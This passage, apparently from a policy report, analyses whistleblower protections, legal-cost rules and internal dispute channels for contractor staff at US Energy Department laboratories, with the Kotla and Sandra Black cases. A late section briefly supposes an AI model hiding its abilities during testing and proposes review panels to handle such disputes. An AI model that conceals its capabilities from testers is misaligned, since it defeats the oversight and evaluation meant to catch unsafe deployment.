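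The date of the contract is a more serious complication. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the statute automatically covers contracts awarded from July 2013 onwards and new task orders under older contracts. Otherwise, it covers an older contract only if the agency adds a clause saying so. Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, so the date should not be a problem for its employees. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's contract dates from 1964, so its staff's coverage may depend on a clause added later.

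Agencies must make their "best efforts" to add the clause whenever they make a major change to an older contract. After a decade of renewals, most of the contracts that GAO found without the clause in 2016 probably now have it, but an employee at one of the older laboratories would be wise to check that theirs does.

### Moving between Section 4712 and Part 708

Under § 708.16, an employee can return to Part 708 if the inspector general drops her complaint after an initial inquiry. If he investigates it fully and the Secretary then rejects it, she cannot return to Part 708 and would have to go to court.

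The deadlines can make even the permitted return difficult. Suppose the Oak Ridge engineer complains to the inspector general 30 days after her demotion, and he drops the case 100 days later. By then 130 days have passed, and Part 708 allows only 90. The rule stops the clock while another body resolves "jurisdictional issues", but the inspector general may have dropped her case because it looked weak, not because of jurisdiction. If the clock kept running, she would need the field office to accept her complaint late. An official might well excuse the delay because she was waiting for the inspector general, but the rule does not guarantee it.

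On a plain reading of the statute, she could also sue 210 days after her complaint, because the Secretary would have issued no order. A lawsuit would give her a jury and possibly more money, but it is expensive. For someone without a lawyer, a hearing before the department's own judge may be more realistic.

If she starts with Part 708 and OHA rules against her, the inspector general can reject a later complaint because another proceeding has already addressed it. She could switch before OHA decides, but she would have to give up her Part 708 case.

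### Who falls outside because of intelligence work

Section 4712 does not apply to the intelligence community, the group of federal agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. That group includes the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which has units at the laboratories.

The statute also excludes some disclosures by employees of the intelligence community's contractors, and this is the exclusion that affects laboratory staff. It does not protect these employees if the disclosure relates to an intelligence body's activities, or if they discovered the information while providing services to one.

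The second condition can exclude warnings that have nothing to do with intelligence. An analyst in Livermore's intelligence unit might report a disabled alarm in her building. Her employer could argue that Section 4712 does not protect her because she found the fault while working for an intelligence body. An engineer who found the same fault in a weapons building could use the statute.

The law is less clear about who counts as working for an intelligence contractor. Triad runs Los Alamos under a contract with the Energy Department, which includes the intelligence office. On a broad reading, all of Triad's employees therefore work for an intelligence contractor. A weapons programmer who heard about a faulty AI tool in the intelligence unit would then have no protection for reporting it, because the warning relates to that unit's activities. She would still be protected for warnings about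 her own weapons work. On a narrow reading, the exclusion affects only people who work under an agreement with the intelligence office itself.

Coverage under Section 4712 depends on the customer, not on whether the work is secret. The section covers work on a secret model of a nuclear weapon but not work on an unclassified translation tool that a laboratory builds for an intelligence agency. If a laboratory ran one AI model for both an intelligence agency and a non-intelligence customer, two employees could report the same fault and only one would have a claim.

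Part 708 does not exclude intelligence work, so staff of these units can still use it if they handle classified information properly. The department's 2026 proposal to put an expiry date on Part 708 is therefore more serious for them than for most of their colleagues. If the rule lapsed, they would have Section 211 for warnings about nuclear law and a much weaker intelligence statute for other matters.

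### What intelligence staff have instead

That statute, section 3234 of Title 50, forbids retaliation in the intelligence community. Congress amended it in January 2018 to address perceived gaps in the protection of contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists demotion, suspension, termination, reassignment and disciplinary action among the actions that count as possible retaliation.

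Section 3234 may not cover everyone Section 4712 excludes. It names six agencies: the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and ODNI. It also covers any other agency or unit the President has determined is mainly engaged in foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, according to the text on FindLaw. The Energy Department's intelligence office seems to fit that description, but its contractors' staff are covered only if the President has made that determination. A Los Alamos employee on an NSA contract therefore has a clearer claim than a colleague who works for the Energy Department's intelligence office.

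The main weakness of section 3234 is enforcement. The President must set up an enforcement system consistent with the one for federal employees, according to PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense*, a summary of the law. An employee who uses section 4712 can take her case to a jury, but under section 3234 she depends on a procedure that the executive branch designs and runs, which is a conflict of interest if the executive branch is also the customer her warning embarrasses.

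The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets an intelligence contractor's employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" take it to an inspector general, as the Congressional Research Service explains. This gives her someone who can lawfully hear a classified warning, but she still needs section 3234 or another law for protection if her employer punishes her.

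### Would the pending bills help?

Section 4712 protects employees who report wrongdoing, but it has no clause for those who refuse to take part in it. Both chambers of Congress passed bills in 2026 to widen the statute, but neither bill had become law by the start of December.

The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Its text (Congressional Record, 2026) would protect workers who refuse orders that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant. This would help a scientist who refuses her manager's order to falsify a progress report, since Part 708 usually does not protect that refusal.

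An employee who discloses wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that it happened, but the bill does not extend that standard to the new clause on refusals. Read literally, the clause protects an employee who refuses an order only if the order really would have required her to break the law. A scientist who refused in good faith but had misread a regulation could lose her case.

The House bill would make several other changes that matter to laboratory staff:

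- Contractors could no longer defend themselves by pointing to an official's binding directive, because no official would have the authority to request retaliation.
- Employers could not use an arbitration agreement to keep a case out of court. The present ban on waivers covers "rights and remedies" but does not mention the forum, which leaves room for argument.
- Former employees would have explicit protection if they gave their warning before they left, which could help someone whose old manager retaliates with a bad reference.

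Supporters of the bill argue that weak protection keeps contractors silent. Eric Burlison, the Republican who presented it to the House, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that a lack of protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. The finding concerns a different department, but the surveys of Energy Department sites suggest the same.

These changes would not help laboratory staff whose warnings fall under the intelligence exclusion, because H.R. 5578 leaves that exclusion unchanged. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* confirms that the House bill does not cover intelligence contractors. An earlier Senate bill, S. 874, would have extended the protections to the intelligence community, according to a summary on the legislation-tracking site Congress Docket.

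The Senate passed another version, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May (Congressional Record, 2026). The House debated it on 30 November and appeared to approve it by voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Republican who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

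If the House passes S. 4631 unchanged, the bill can go straight to the President. If Congress passes neither bill by 3 January 2027, both lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Bipartisan support makes a new attempt likely, but the bills do not protect a laboratory employee who refuses an unlawful order today.

### The three laws side by side

| | Part 708 | Section 211 | Section 4712 |
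|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Staff of contractors whose work relates directly to an Energy Department site | Staff of nuclear licence holders, and of Energy Department contractors with nuclear indemnity | Staff of federal contractors and grant recipients, with an exclusion for intelligence work |
| Subject | Substantial violations of law, danger to workers or the public, fraud, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority | Violations of nuclear law | Violations related to a contract or grant, danger to the public, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority |
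| Refusing work | Protected for health and safety, under strict conditions | Protected if the work breaks nuclear law | Not covered |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | 3 years |
| Forum | Energy Department | Labor Department, then federal court after a year without a decision | Inspector general and Secretary of Energy, then federal court after a denial or 210 days |
| Burden | Contributing factor; employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Same | Same |
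| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, transfer preference, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, damages (including for distress), legal costs | Reinstatement, compensatory damages (including back pay), legal costs; exemplary damages possible if the employer disobeys an order |

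## What does retaliation cost a contractor, and who pays?

A laboratory operator accused of retaliation can usually ask the Energy Department to pay its legal fees, and sometimes the settlement or award. Whether the department pays depends on which law the employee used, how the case ended and how one federal official judges the facts. Since 2005 Congress and the department have made it harder for operators to recover the costs of a case they lose, but that official still has wide discretion.

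### How a legal bill reaches the taxpayer

Laboratory operators work under contracts that repay their costs, so the department pays their legal bills, like their electricity bills, if the costs are allowable. An allowable cost must be reasonable, relate to the contract, and comply with the contract's terms and the federal cost rules.

Part 719 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Contractor Legal Management Requirements*, governs how contractors manage their legal bills. It covers every management and operating contract. Within 60 days of winning a contract, an operator must submit a plan for choosing and supervising outside lawyers. It must also submit a legal budget every year, and it normally needs advance approval to send a second lawyer to a deposition. Each law firm invoice must include a statement that the firm expects the government to reimburse the contractor.

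The Department of Energy's *Contractor Legal Management Requirements* (2016), a chapter of its purchasing guide, describes legal costs that break these rules as "expressly unallowable". Following the rules does not guarantee payment, because only a contracting officer, the federal official with authority over the contract, can decide that a cost is allowable.

The department also controls much of the defence. An operator must tell it immediately about any legal proceeding that arises from the contract, and the department can take over the case or settle it. The operator needs permission from Department Counsel, a government lawyer who often works in the local field office, for any settlement that requires it to pay $25,000 or more. That permission does not commit the department to reimbursing the money.

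Part 719 could disappear along with Part 708, because the department's pending proposal would give both the same one-year expiry date, as Foley & Lardner note. The standard litigation clause in laboratory contracts, *Insurance—litigation and claims*, requires operators to follow Part 719 only "if applicable", so that duty would probably lapse too. The separate purchasing rules on allowable costs would remain.

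### Which costs the government will cover

The department applies its own cost rule, *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*, to complaints under Part 708 and Section 211 and to most retaliation lawsuits. The contracting officer may pay the operator's costs provisionally during the case. When the case ends, the officer makes a final decision based on the contract, the facts and the federal policy against reprisals. These costs include damages and the employee's legal fees, so the government could in principle pay both sides' lawyers as well as the damages.

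In August 2005, Congress barred the Energy Department from reimbursing legal fees that a contractor incurs after it loses a retaliation case on the merits, unless a higher body reverses the decision. The Department of Labor's *Excerpts from Conference Report 109-190* reproduces the provision. The ban does not cover fees incurred before the loss or contracts that already required reimbursement when Congress passed it.

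In a Part 708 case, the ban starts only after the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) rules against the contractor, so a contractor that loses before the hearing judge can still ask the government to pay for its appeal to the director. Under Section 211, the ban starts earlier, when the Labor Department's judge rules.

Section 4712 complaints come under a stricter rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*. The contracting officer should generally withhold payment of the contractor's legal costs until the case ends. If paying sooner is in the government's interest, the contractor must offer security and agree to repay any disallowed costs with interest. The contractor can recover nothing if the Secretary of Energy orders it to take corrective action, and at most 80 percent of its legal costs if it wins.

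The regulation is less clear about jury verdicts. It bars reimbursement after a "monetary penalty" or an order from the head of the agency, and its definition of a penalty excludes compensatory damages. If an employee loses before the Secretary and then wins compensation from a jury, neither condition is met. The contractor would probably still have trouble billing the government. Jackson Kelly's *Allowability of Contractor Litigation Defense and Settlement Costs Under FAR 31.205-47* describes a discrimination case in which the federal appeals court for government contract disputes held that a contractor cannot recover the costs of breaking a promise in its own contract. The same argument should work where the contract includes a whistleblower clause.

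Laboratory contracts also exclude reimbursement for liabilities that an operator's managers cause through wilful misconduct, bad faith or a failure to use prudent business judgement. Retaliation is usually deliberate, so this exclusion could apply to it. A purchasing rule called *Contract clause* applies the business-judgement part to non-profit operators only if their contracts include it.

### The 2016 guidance

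The Department of Energy's *Provisional Reimbursement and Allowability of Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions* (August 2016) sets out how contracting officers should use their discretion. Before paying anything provisionally in a Part 708 or Section 211 case, an officer must obtain a written account of the facts and consider whether the contractor has a history of reprisals. Every whistleblower case now counts as a "significant matter" under Part 719, so a detailed budget for the defence is required even if it is expected to cost less than $100,000.

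Winning does not by itself entitle a contractor to payment under the guidance, which is most explicit about contractors that lose at first and then win on appeal. The officer may allow their costs, but should first read both decisions to see why the outcome changed. If an appeals court dismissed the case only because the employee sued too late, the officer can still give some weight to the original finding of retaliation.

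When a Part 708 or Section 211 case settles, the officer has to judge whether the contractor probably retaliated. If so, the costs "may not be allowed", which could mean either that the officer must refuse them or that the officer might refuse them.

The test for a Section 4712 settlement is much harder for the contractor to meet. The officer can allow costs only if there was "very little likelihood" that the employee would have won on the merits. The contractor cannot meet it by arguing that it settled for fear of a sympathetic jury, because the officer must consider only what actually happened.

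### One case with three endings

Suppose the Oak Ridge engineer's employer spends $400,000 on lawyers up to the first decision. If it loses, it owes her $200,000 and spends another $100,000 on an appeal that fails. If it settles just before the decision, it also pays her $200,000. Assuming that all its bills are reasonable and it has followed Part 719, it could recover these amounts:

| Ending | Operator's total cost | Recoverable under Section 211 | Recoverable under Section 4712 |
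|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loses, and its appeal fails | $700,000 | $0 to $600,000 | $0 |
| Operator settles | $600,000 | $0 to $600,000 | $0 to $480,000 |
| Operator wins | $400,000 | $0 to $400,000 | $0 to $320,000 |

When an operator loses a Section 211 case, the 2005 ban removes only the $100,000 cost of the appeal from its claim. The ban does not require the officer to refuse the remaining $600,000, but an officer who has seen a judge's finding of retaliation would probably refuse most or all of it. The operator would then have to return any provisional payments for the refused costs.

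The $480,000 figure for a settlement assumes that the 80 percent cap applies to the payment to the engineer as well as the lawyers' bills, which seems to be what the 2016 guidance means. To recover any of that money, the operator would have to show that her claim was very weak.

This strict test can make fighting cheaper than settling. Suppose the engineer has a reasonable claim under Section 4712 and offers to settle for $200,000 after the operator has spent $100,000 on lawyers. Settling would cost the operator $300,000 of its own money. If it fights and wins, it can recover $320,000 of its $400,000 legal bill and pay only the remaining $80,000. If it loses and does not appeal, it pays $600,000. On average, fighting is cheaper for the operator if its chance of winning is above about 58 percent. Without reimbursement, even a win would cost it $400,000, so it would always save money by settling.

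A commenter on the interim rule for Section 4712 cases raised a related objection. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Allowability of Legal Costs for Whistleblower Proceedings* (2014), the commenter thought the rule effectively prohibited settlements because it disallowed costs whenever a case "could have led" to an order for corrective action. The exception for very weak claims helps only a little, since contractors have the least reason to settle those.

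### Dee Kotla's eight years against Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fired Dee Kotla, a computer support technician, in February 1997 after she had worked there for 13 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Sides With Claim of Reprisal*, she said the laboratory fired her because she had testified for a colleague in a sexual harassment suit against the University of California, which then ran the laboratory, and had complained about pay differences between men and women. The laboratory said in its *LLNL Media Statement on Kotla Case* that it fired her because she had used its equipment for an outside business and deleted files during the investigation.

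A jury awarded Dee Kotla $1 million in March 2002. A California appeals court overturned the judgment after the laboratory and the university complained of errors in the evidence the jury heard (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Appeals Court Rules in Favor of Lab in Dee Kotla Case*). A second jury awarded her about $2.1 million in March 2005.

The dispute ended that October, when the laboratory agreed to pay $3.95 million for her legal fees and costs. It had already paid her about $2.17 million, so the total was $6.1 million. These figures come from her lawyers' press release, *Kotla Case Finally Settled On October 28, 2005* (Gwilliam, Ivary, Chiosso, Cavalli & Brewer, 2005). The lawyers claimed that the laboratory could have settled early on for $500,000, about a twelfth of that total.

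Her lawyers, who won the case, also estimated that it would cost taxpayers well over $10 million. That implies at least $3.9 million for the laboratory's own defence, a figure they had to guess because the laboratory had not yet accounted for those costs. The estimate also assumes that the government would reimburse everything.

Gwilliam, Ivary, Chiosso, Cavalli & Brewer credited publicity about Kotla's case for the 2005 ban on reimbursing legal fees incurred after a loss. But the ban would have made little difference in that case. The appeals court reversed the first judgment, so the ban would not have applied to the fees for that appeal or the second trial. It could have applied only to fees from the last seven months of the dispute, after the second verdict. The ban also covers only retaliation over certain protected disclosures, which might not include testimony about sexual harassment.

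### Fines, fees and losing the contract

The department can also penalize a contractor directly. A rule it adopted at the end of 2016 allows civil penalties for retaliation over nuclear safety under 10 CFR Part 820, its nuclear safety enforcement procedure. The rule does not cover retaliation for reporting fraud unless the report also concerned nuclear safety.

The statute behind the fines, the U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties*, requires the Secretary to consider how serious the violation was, how much the contractor was to blame, whether it had done the same thing before, and whether it can pay and stay in business. The Secretary can reduce or cancel a penalty.

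Before this change, GAO had counted only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. The number issued since then would be the best test of whether the rule has had an effect.

A fine can also leave an operator to pay the part of its legal bill that it expected to recover. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, if the government fines a contractor for misconduct, the contractor cannot recover its costs in a Section 4712 case about the same misconduct.

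The Department of Energy could still fine contractors if Part 708 expired, because its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set no expiry date for Part 820. But the enforcement office needs a confirmed finding of retaliation before it acts, and there would be fewer of those findings without Part 708.

A cut in the contractor's fee could hurt it more than a fine. The fee is the contractor's profit, so it can't bill the government for the loss. But the Tamosaitis case, in which Bechtel stood to lose $6 million, suggests that fees can also give managers a reason to silence people.

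Ending the contract would be the most severe penalty and the least likely, partly because the department would need another company ready to run the site.

### Can a contractor outlast an employee at public expense?

Critics say that reimbursement lets a contractor keep fighting until the employee gives up. Their argument is strongest for the period before the final decision, when a dismissed engineer has to pay a lawyer without a salary while the government may be paying her employer's legal bills. It doesn't help her if the officer demands the money back after she has dropped her case or accepted a poor offer.

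Defenders of reimbursement argue that an operator doing the government's work should not have to pay to defend itself against meritless suits. A company that dismisses someone for a good reason can still spend several hundred thousand dollars proving it. If the government refused to reimburse operators even when they clearly won, they would probably demand higher fees or avoid disciplining anyone who had ever raised a concern, and either would be bad for the public.

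Defenders of reimbursement have the better argument when a contractor clearly wins, but that argument does not justify reimbursing a contractor found to have retaliated. For costs incurred during a case, the Section 4712 rule, under which the government withholds payment or requires security, is a reasonable compromise. Running a laboratory does not seem to require a looser rule for Part 708 and Section 211 cases. If the department adopted the stricter rule, it would need to treat early settlements more generously, or contractors would have another reason to keep contesting cases.

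Even with stricter cost rules, the department would have a conflict of interest. Part 719 describes the department and its contractors as typically having "common legal and strategic interests" in lawsuits, mainly because the department pays. It therefore lets them share confidential legal documents without losing the right to withhold those documents from the employee. In a Part 708 case, a government lawyer in the field office may oversee the contractor's defence while colleagues in the same office decide whether the employee's complaint can go ahead.

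## How can staff press a technical disagreement inside the system?

An engineer can win a retaliation case without anyone deciding whether her warning was correct. The Energy Department has two internal channels that can examine the warning itself, and contractor staff can use both. The Employee Concerns Program takes complaints about almost anything at a site, including safety, security, fraud and bad management. The Differing Professional Opinion process puts a technical dispute about safety, health or the environment before a panel.

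Each channel has its own departmental order. The order for the concerns programme dates from January 2019, and the department's catalogue entry, Rodriguez de Varela's *DOE O 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program* (2019), still listed it as current in November 2025. The order on differing opinions dates from 2011. The department amended it in 2016, and its web page for the process still used the amended version in December 2025. It is unclear whether the department changed either order in 2026.

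### What happens to a concern

The concerns programme encourages employees to raise a concern with their supervisor or through another existing system first. If that fails, they can go to the department's concerns managers, who work at headquarters and in the field offices. Some contractors also run a concerns office.

The Department of Energy's *A simplified overview of the Employee Concerns Program (ECP) process* describes two ways the ECP office can handle a concern. It can settle the concern informally, dismiss it or transfer it, and then close the file. Alternatively, it can investigate the concern or refer it, which involves interviews, a document review and a report with recommendations, after which the office advises management and closes the file. The outline includes no step for checking whether management acted.

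A referral can send a concern back to the contractor it is about. This makes sense for a broken ventilation alarm, which the contractor's own technicians can probably fix fastest. But if a manager had the alarm switched off, referral is less suitable because the investigators may work for him.

The Department of Energy's employee concerns programme can offer confidentiality, which Part 708 cannot. *DOE Employee Concerns Program* calls confidentiality "a cornerstone" of the programme, because some people will come forward only if they believe their names will stay secret. This may not help much in a small team, because an investigator who asks about one machine narrows the possible sources of the complaint to the people who use it.

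### Sandra Black's dismissal

Sandra Black ran the concerns office at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for the contractor Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, a joint venture of Fluor, Honeywell and Newport News Nuclear. She started at the site as a secretary in 1980, became a concerns investigator in 1994 and took over the office in 2009.

The main source on her case is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712* (2017). In January 2014 her supervisor, a vice-president, wrote that her integrity was "without question". In September the company gave her a $2,500 award for work beyond her normal performance.

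On 27 October 2014, GAO interviewed Black and her assistant for its audit of whistleblower protection. The vice-president had told her beforehand that she could say whatever she wanted, including things that reflected badly on the company. Black told the auditors that managers had interfered in her office's work, and gave four examples:

- An employee complained of retaliation after he criticised a subcontractor that serviced gloveboxes, the sealed boxes in which staff handle hazardous material. Black's office agreed with him. She said that the company's deputy general counsel then told her and her assistant to change the findings, and that both refused.
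- Nuclear safety staff said they were too afraid of retaliation to report hazards. Her office confirmed the complaint. According to Black, a vice-president then wrote a rebuttal that identified the employees.
- Someone reported that the site stored surplus chemicals improperly. Black said that an executive seemed more interested in who had complained, and called that person a "rat".
- Employees complained that the company did not pay them for their lunch break. Black said that the deputy general counsel pressed her to close the case and leave it to the company's lawyers.

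Three weeks after the interview, the company told Black that it was moving her to a new job with no written description. She protested to the company's president, who let her stay and had her report directly to the president's office. Black welcomed this because she thought it would make the concerns office independent. But on 8 December the personnel department completed the paperwork for her dismissal. Eight days later the company announced the new reporting line, and on 7 January 2015 it dismissed her for "unsatisfactory job performance". Black told the Miami Herald that the only reason was "retaliation for doing my job correctly with integrity".

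The company's managers gave the inspector general a different account. The president said that Black was belligerent and swore when they discussed the transfer, and that she did not get on with other managers and would not help close cases on time. Managers were also offended that Black made them sign confidentiality agreements before telling them who had complained.

Some of this may be true. Slow investigations are a failing in a complaints office, and even the vice-president who had praised Black thought hers took too long. But the company could not produce any written criticism of her work from before the dismissal, and the president had not known about the September award.

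### How she got her job back

Black filed a Part 708 complaint on the 90th day, the last one allowed, and a Labor Department complaint in July 2015, four days before its 180-day deadline. The Department of Energy Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Sandra Black* (2015) upheld the dismissal of her Part 708 complaint because both complaints concerned the same firing. It also rejected her argument that running a concerns office is automatically a protected activity. A concerns manager who wants to use Part 708 must therefore point to a specific disclosure, even though her job is to handle other people's disclosures.

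Her case survived because of Section 4712, which was still a pilot scheme when she complained. In January 2017 the inspector general found that her disclosure to GAO had contributed to her dismissal, and that the company had not proved it would have dismissed her anyway. A month later, the Office of Hearings and Appeals ordered the company to reinstate her.

The company agreed to take her back as manager of the concerns office from 1 April 2017, almost 27 months after dismissing her. It also had to pay her nearly $372,000, according to the Associated Press (2017). The company still denied that it had fired her over the GAO review.

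In November 2017 the Department of Energy (2017) proposed fining the company $320,000 under its worker safety rule. The notice does not name Black but describes the same events. The department counted the retaliation and three of the concerns she had raised with GAO as separate instances, at $80,000 each, and criticised the company for not clearly telling staff how the case had ended. A spokesperson said the company took "great pride" in its safety culture and had not decided how to respond, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 43*.

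### A complaints office that the employer staffs

A concerns office inside the company has the advantage that its staff know the site and can call the right engineer the same day. Black's office also made findings against the company, so an employer can pay for an honest investigation.

The difficulty is that managers have power over investigations whose findings they may dislike. Black's supervisor wrote her appraisals and was responsible for the chemical programme that her office investigated. The company's lawyers had a say in cases that an employee might later use to sue the company. The president faulted Black for not closing cases on time, and such pressure could lead a less stubborn manager to close cases before the problems were solved.

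Having the office report to someone more senior does not solve this. Black reported directly to the president for about five weeks before the president dismissed her.

GAO's auditors faced similar pressure at a weapons site they did not name. The contractor insisted on having its lawyer at their meetings, even the one with the officer who handled whistleblower complaints. The lawyer told the officer not to answer some questions and answered others for the officer, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

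The department issued its current order on the programme two years after the ruling in Black's favour. Brouillette (2019), then deputy secretary, presented the order as an important improvement in *Department of Energy Order 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program*. The order includes requirements for contractors, but it mainly directs the federal staff who run the department's own concerns offices.

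I think a more useful safeguard would be to require the department's consent before a contractor can dismiss or transfer the head of its concerns office. That would make a bad manager harder to replace, but it would also help protect a good one from being removed for being inconvenient.

### Filing a Differing Professional Opinion

In the Differing Professional Opinion process, federal officials make the decision instead of the contractor. The Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011) lets anyone working on a departmental project file an opinion, including contractor and subcontractor employees. The opinion must differ from a management decision or an established policy or practice, and the employee must believe that nobody has considered it adequately. Failure to act on it must also carry a reasonable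 probability of significant harm to safety, health or the environment.

In one example from the order, an engineer could file an opinion because a safety analysis had not dealt with the risk that chemicals in an operation could react and expose workers to chlorine. The order treats an employee's inability to do a task because of a back problem as a personnel issue, which is outside the process. Disputes about pay, work assignments and contract fees are also normally excluded, and allegations of fraud go to the inspector general. Employees cannot file opinions anonymously or confidentially, so anyone who needs secrecy has to use the concerns programme.

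The employee must first try to settle the matter through ordinary channels. UCOR, the clean-up contractor at Oak Ridge, tells its staff about an internal procedure for technical concerns and explains how to contact the department if that procedure fails. In her filing, the employee describes the problem, its possible consequences and how to fix it. She can also suggest experts for the panel.

A federal official who manages the process, usually a safety specialist, checks the filing and appoints the panel. The panel can have just one member, but a department employee must chair it, so a sole member is always a department employee. At least one member must know the subject and, "where practicable", one should come from the filing employee's list. The order excludes people with authority over her, people who helped make the disputed decision and anyone with a personal or financial interest in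 the outcome.

The panel only makes recommendations. An under secretary appoints another senior official to make the decision, and that official needs the under secretary's agreement to depart from the panel's advice. These are the standard time limits:

| Step | Working days allowed | Total since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts or rejects the filing | 10 | 10 |
| Manager appoints the panel | 25 from acceptance | 35 |
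| Panel reports | 65 from acceptance | 75 |
| Official decides | 15 from the report | 90 |
| Employee appeals | 35 from the decision | 125 |
| Under secretary decides the appeal | 45 from the appeal | 170 |

The first decision should therefore take about 18 weeks, and an appeal can bring the total to 34. The manager can approve a longer schedule for the first decision but not for the appeal. If danger is imminent, the manager must alert the responsible managers immediately, and an under secretary can stop the work until the dispute is settled.

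The appeal is not fully independent of the decision it reviews. If the panel agrees with the employee but the deciding official rejects its advice, that rejection needs the under secretary's approval. The employee's appeal then goes to the same under secretary, who can decide it without a new panel.

The department does not appear to publish how many opinions employees file or how the cases end, and the order does not require it to publish decisions. I know of no completed case with a public outcome, so it is hard to tell whether staff use the process or whether it works.

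### Getting an answer to the technical question

Even a flawed process for technical disagreements can give an employee a ruling on the hazard, which a retaliation complaint usually does not. In the weapons-drawings case, the Office of Hearings and Appeals did not decide whether changing the drawings without approval was dangerous. A technical panel would have had to consider that question if the employee could show a risk to safety, health or the environment.

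An employee can also file a differing opinion before anyone has punished her. The Oak Ridge engineer could have asked for a panel while she still had her old job. The panel could have recommended switching the alarm back on, though it could not have reversed her demotion. The order forbids retaliation but relies on Part 708 and the other whistleblower laws to deal with it.

A ruling can help managers too. If independent experts find that the engineer was wrong, her manager can point to their finding to explain why the work is going ahead, rather than asking staff to trust him.

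### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longer record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar process that is better documented publicly. Staff can use it to challenge the agency's decisions about the reactors it regulates. Employees and contractors can dispute legal and policy positions as well as technical ones, and the NRC has published the number of filings by year.

NRC staff can also use the agency's Non-Concurrence Process to object to a position while it is still in draft, when managers can change it without reversing a decision. Staff apparently never filed more than 25 of these objections in a year between 2007 and 2019, judging by the agency's chart for that period, whose scale stops at 25.

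In a 2017 case, NRC staff challenged the agency's approval of requests from a plant's owner. A panel reported on 5 June, and the director of the office that licenses reactors decided the case on 28 June. The agency published the opinions, the panel's report and the decision on 21 July, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. The article's subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", suggests that the director decided against the staff despite accepting some of their arguments.

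The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, also objects to how the agency forms its panels. A panel has at least three members, and the employee can nominate only one, so her supporters will not have a majority. I find this less worrying than who makes the final decision, because a panel chosen mostly by the employee would not be very credible either. At both agencies a senior manager makes that decision, and in the 2017 case that manager ran the office responsible for reactor licensing.

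Because the NRC published the 2017 case, outsiders could check the agency's reasoning. The Energy Department's order does not guarantee them that chance. The NRC was not always so open about older disputes. In response to a 2010 freedom of information request, it released records of one filed in October 2008.

It is harder to say what happens to the people who file. The NRC collected complaints and suggestions about its processes for differing views and drafted recommendations on the most common ones. The NRC (2023) has since set new time goals, introduced a rapid resolution process, and allowed deputy office directors to decide cases. These changes may make the process faster, but they do not show whether filing hurts someone's career.

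### What an AI version would need

Some AI disputes would fit the Energy Department's process. A chemist could file an opinion if she thought an AI agent might mix the wrong chemicals. But a tester who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities would first have to show a reasonable probability of significant harm to safety, health or the environment. A version of the process for AI work should also accept disputes about whether a test is reliable enough to justify using the model.

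The panel would need reviewers who understand AI and can see the evidence. For a classified model, they would have to hold the right clearances and have an established need to know before a dispute began, because the manager has only 25 working days from acceptance to appoint a panel. The department could keep a pool of cleared reviewers, perhaps from universities and other laboratories. The rule against financial interests should exclude the developer's own staff, and it might have to exclude its competitors' too.

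Those reviewers would need access to the same model version, settings and tools as the employee who raised the problem. They would also need the complete test records, including failed runs, because a summary by the team being challenged could leave out the evidence that matters. Someone would have to preserve all this as soon as the employee filed, in case an update replaced the model.

The current order requires laboratory contractors to help the department resolve disputes. A company that only supplies the model may have no such duty, so the laboratory would need to require access for reviewers in its agreement with the company.

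The time limit would have to be shorter than the deployment cycle, the time between one version of a model and the next. If a laboratory updated its model every three months, an 18-week review could end with a ruling on a version no longer in use. A panel might instead give a first answer within two weeks and conduct a fuller review afterwards.

Even two weeks may be too long if the model is about to go into use. But an automatic halt after every filing would let one mistaken employee stop a project. It would be better to have a few cleared reviewers, independent of the project, decide within a day or two whether deployment should wait for the panel.

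## Does reliability monitoring discourage dissent?

The Human Reliability Program requires staff in sensitive nuclear posts to pass a yearly check of their health, habits and behaviour, part of which their own supervisor carries out. Engineers who file technical objections at weapons sites may be among those checked. There is little public evidence that managers use the program to silence people, or that staff keep quiet because of it. But a single supervisor can immediately take a critic off sensitive work, and the rules set no deadline for deciding whether the removal was justified.

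### Who is in the programme and what it checks

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, also known as Part 712, applies to federal and contractor staff in four groups of jobs:

- jobs with access to the largest and best-guarded quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, or responsibility for moving or protecting them
- jobs that involve working with, protecting or transporting nuclear explosives or selected components
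- jobs with access to information about weaknesses in the protection of nuclear shipments
- other jobs that could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", if a senior official agrees to add them

Members need a Q clearance and must be recertified at least every 12 months. Each year a member's supervisor reviews her behaviour, a doctor examines her, a psychologist interviews her, and a federal security specialist reviews her file. She also takes a psychological test when she joins and every third year. A management official then weighs all the results except the security review, which goes to the federal official who certifies her.

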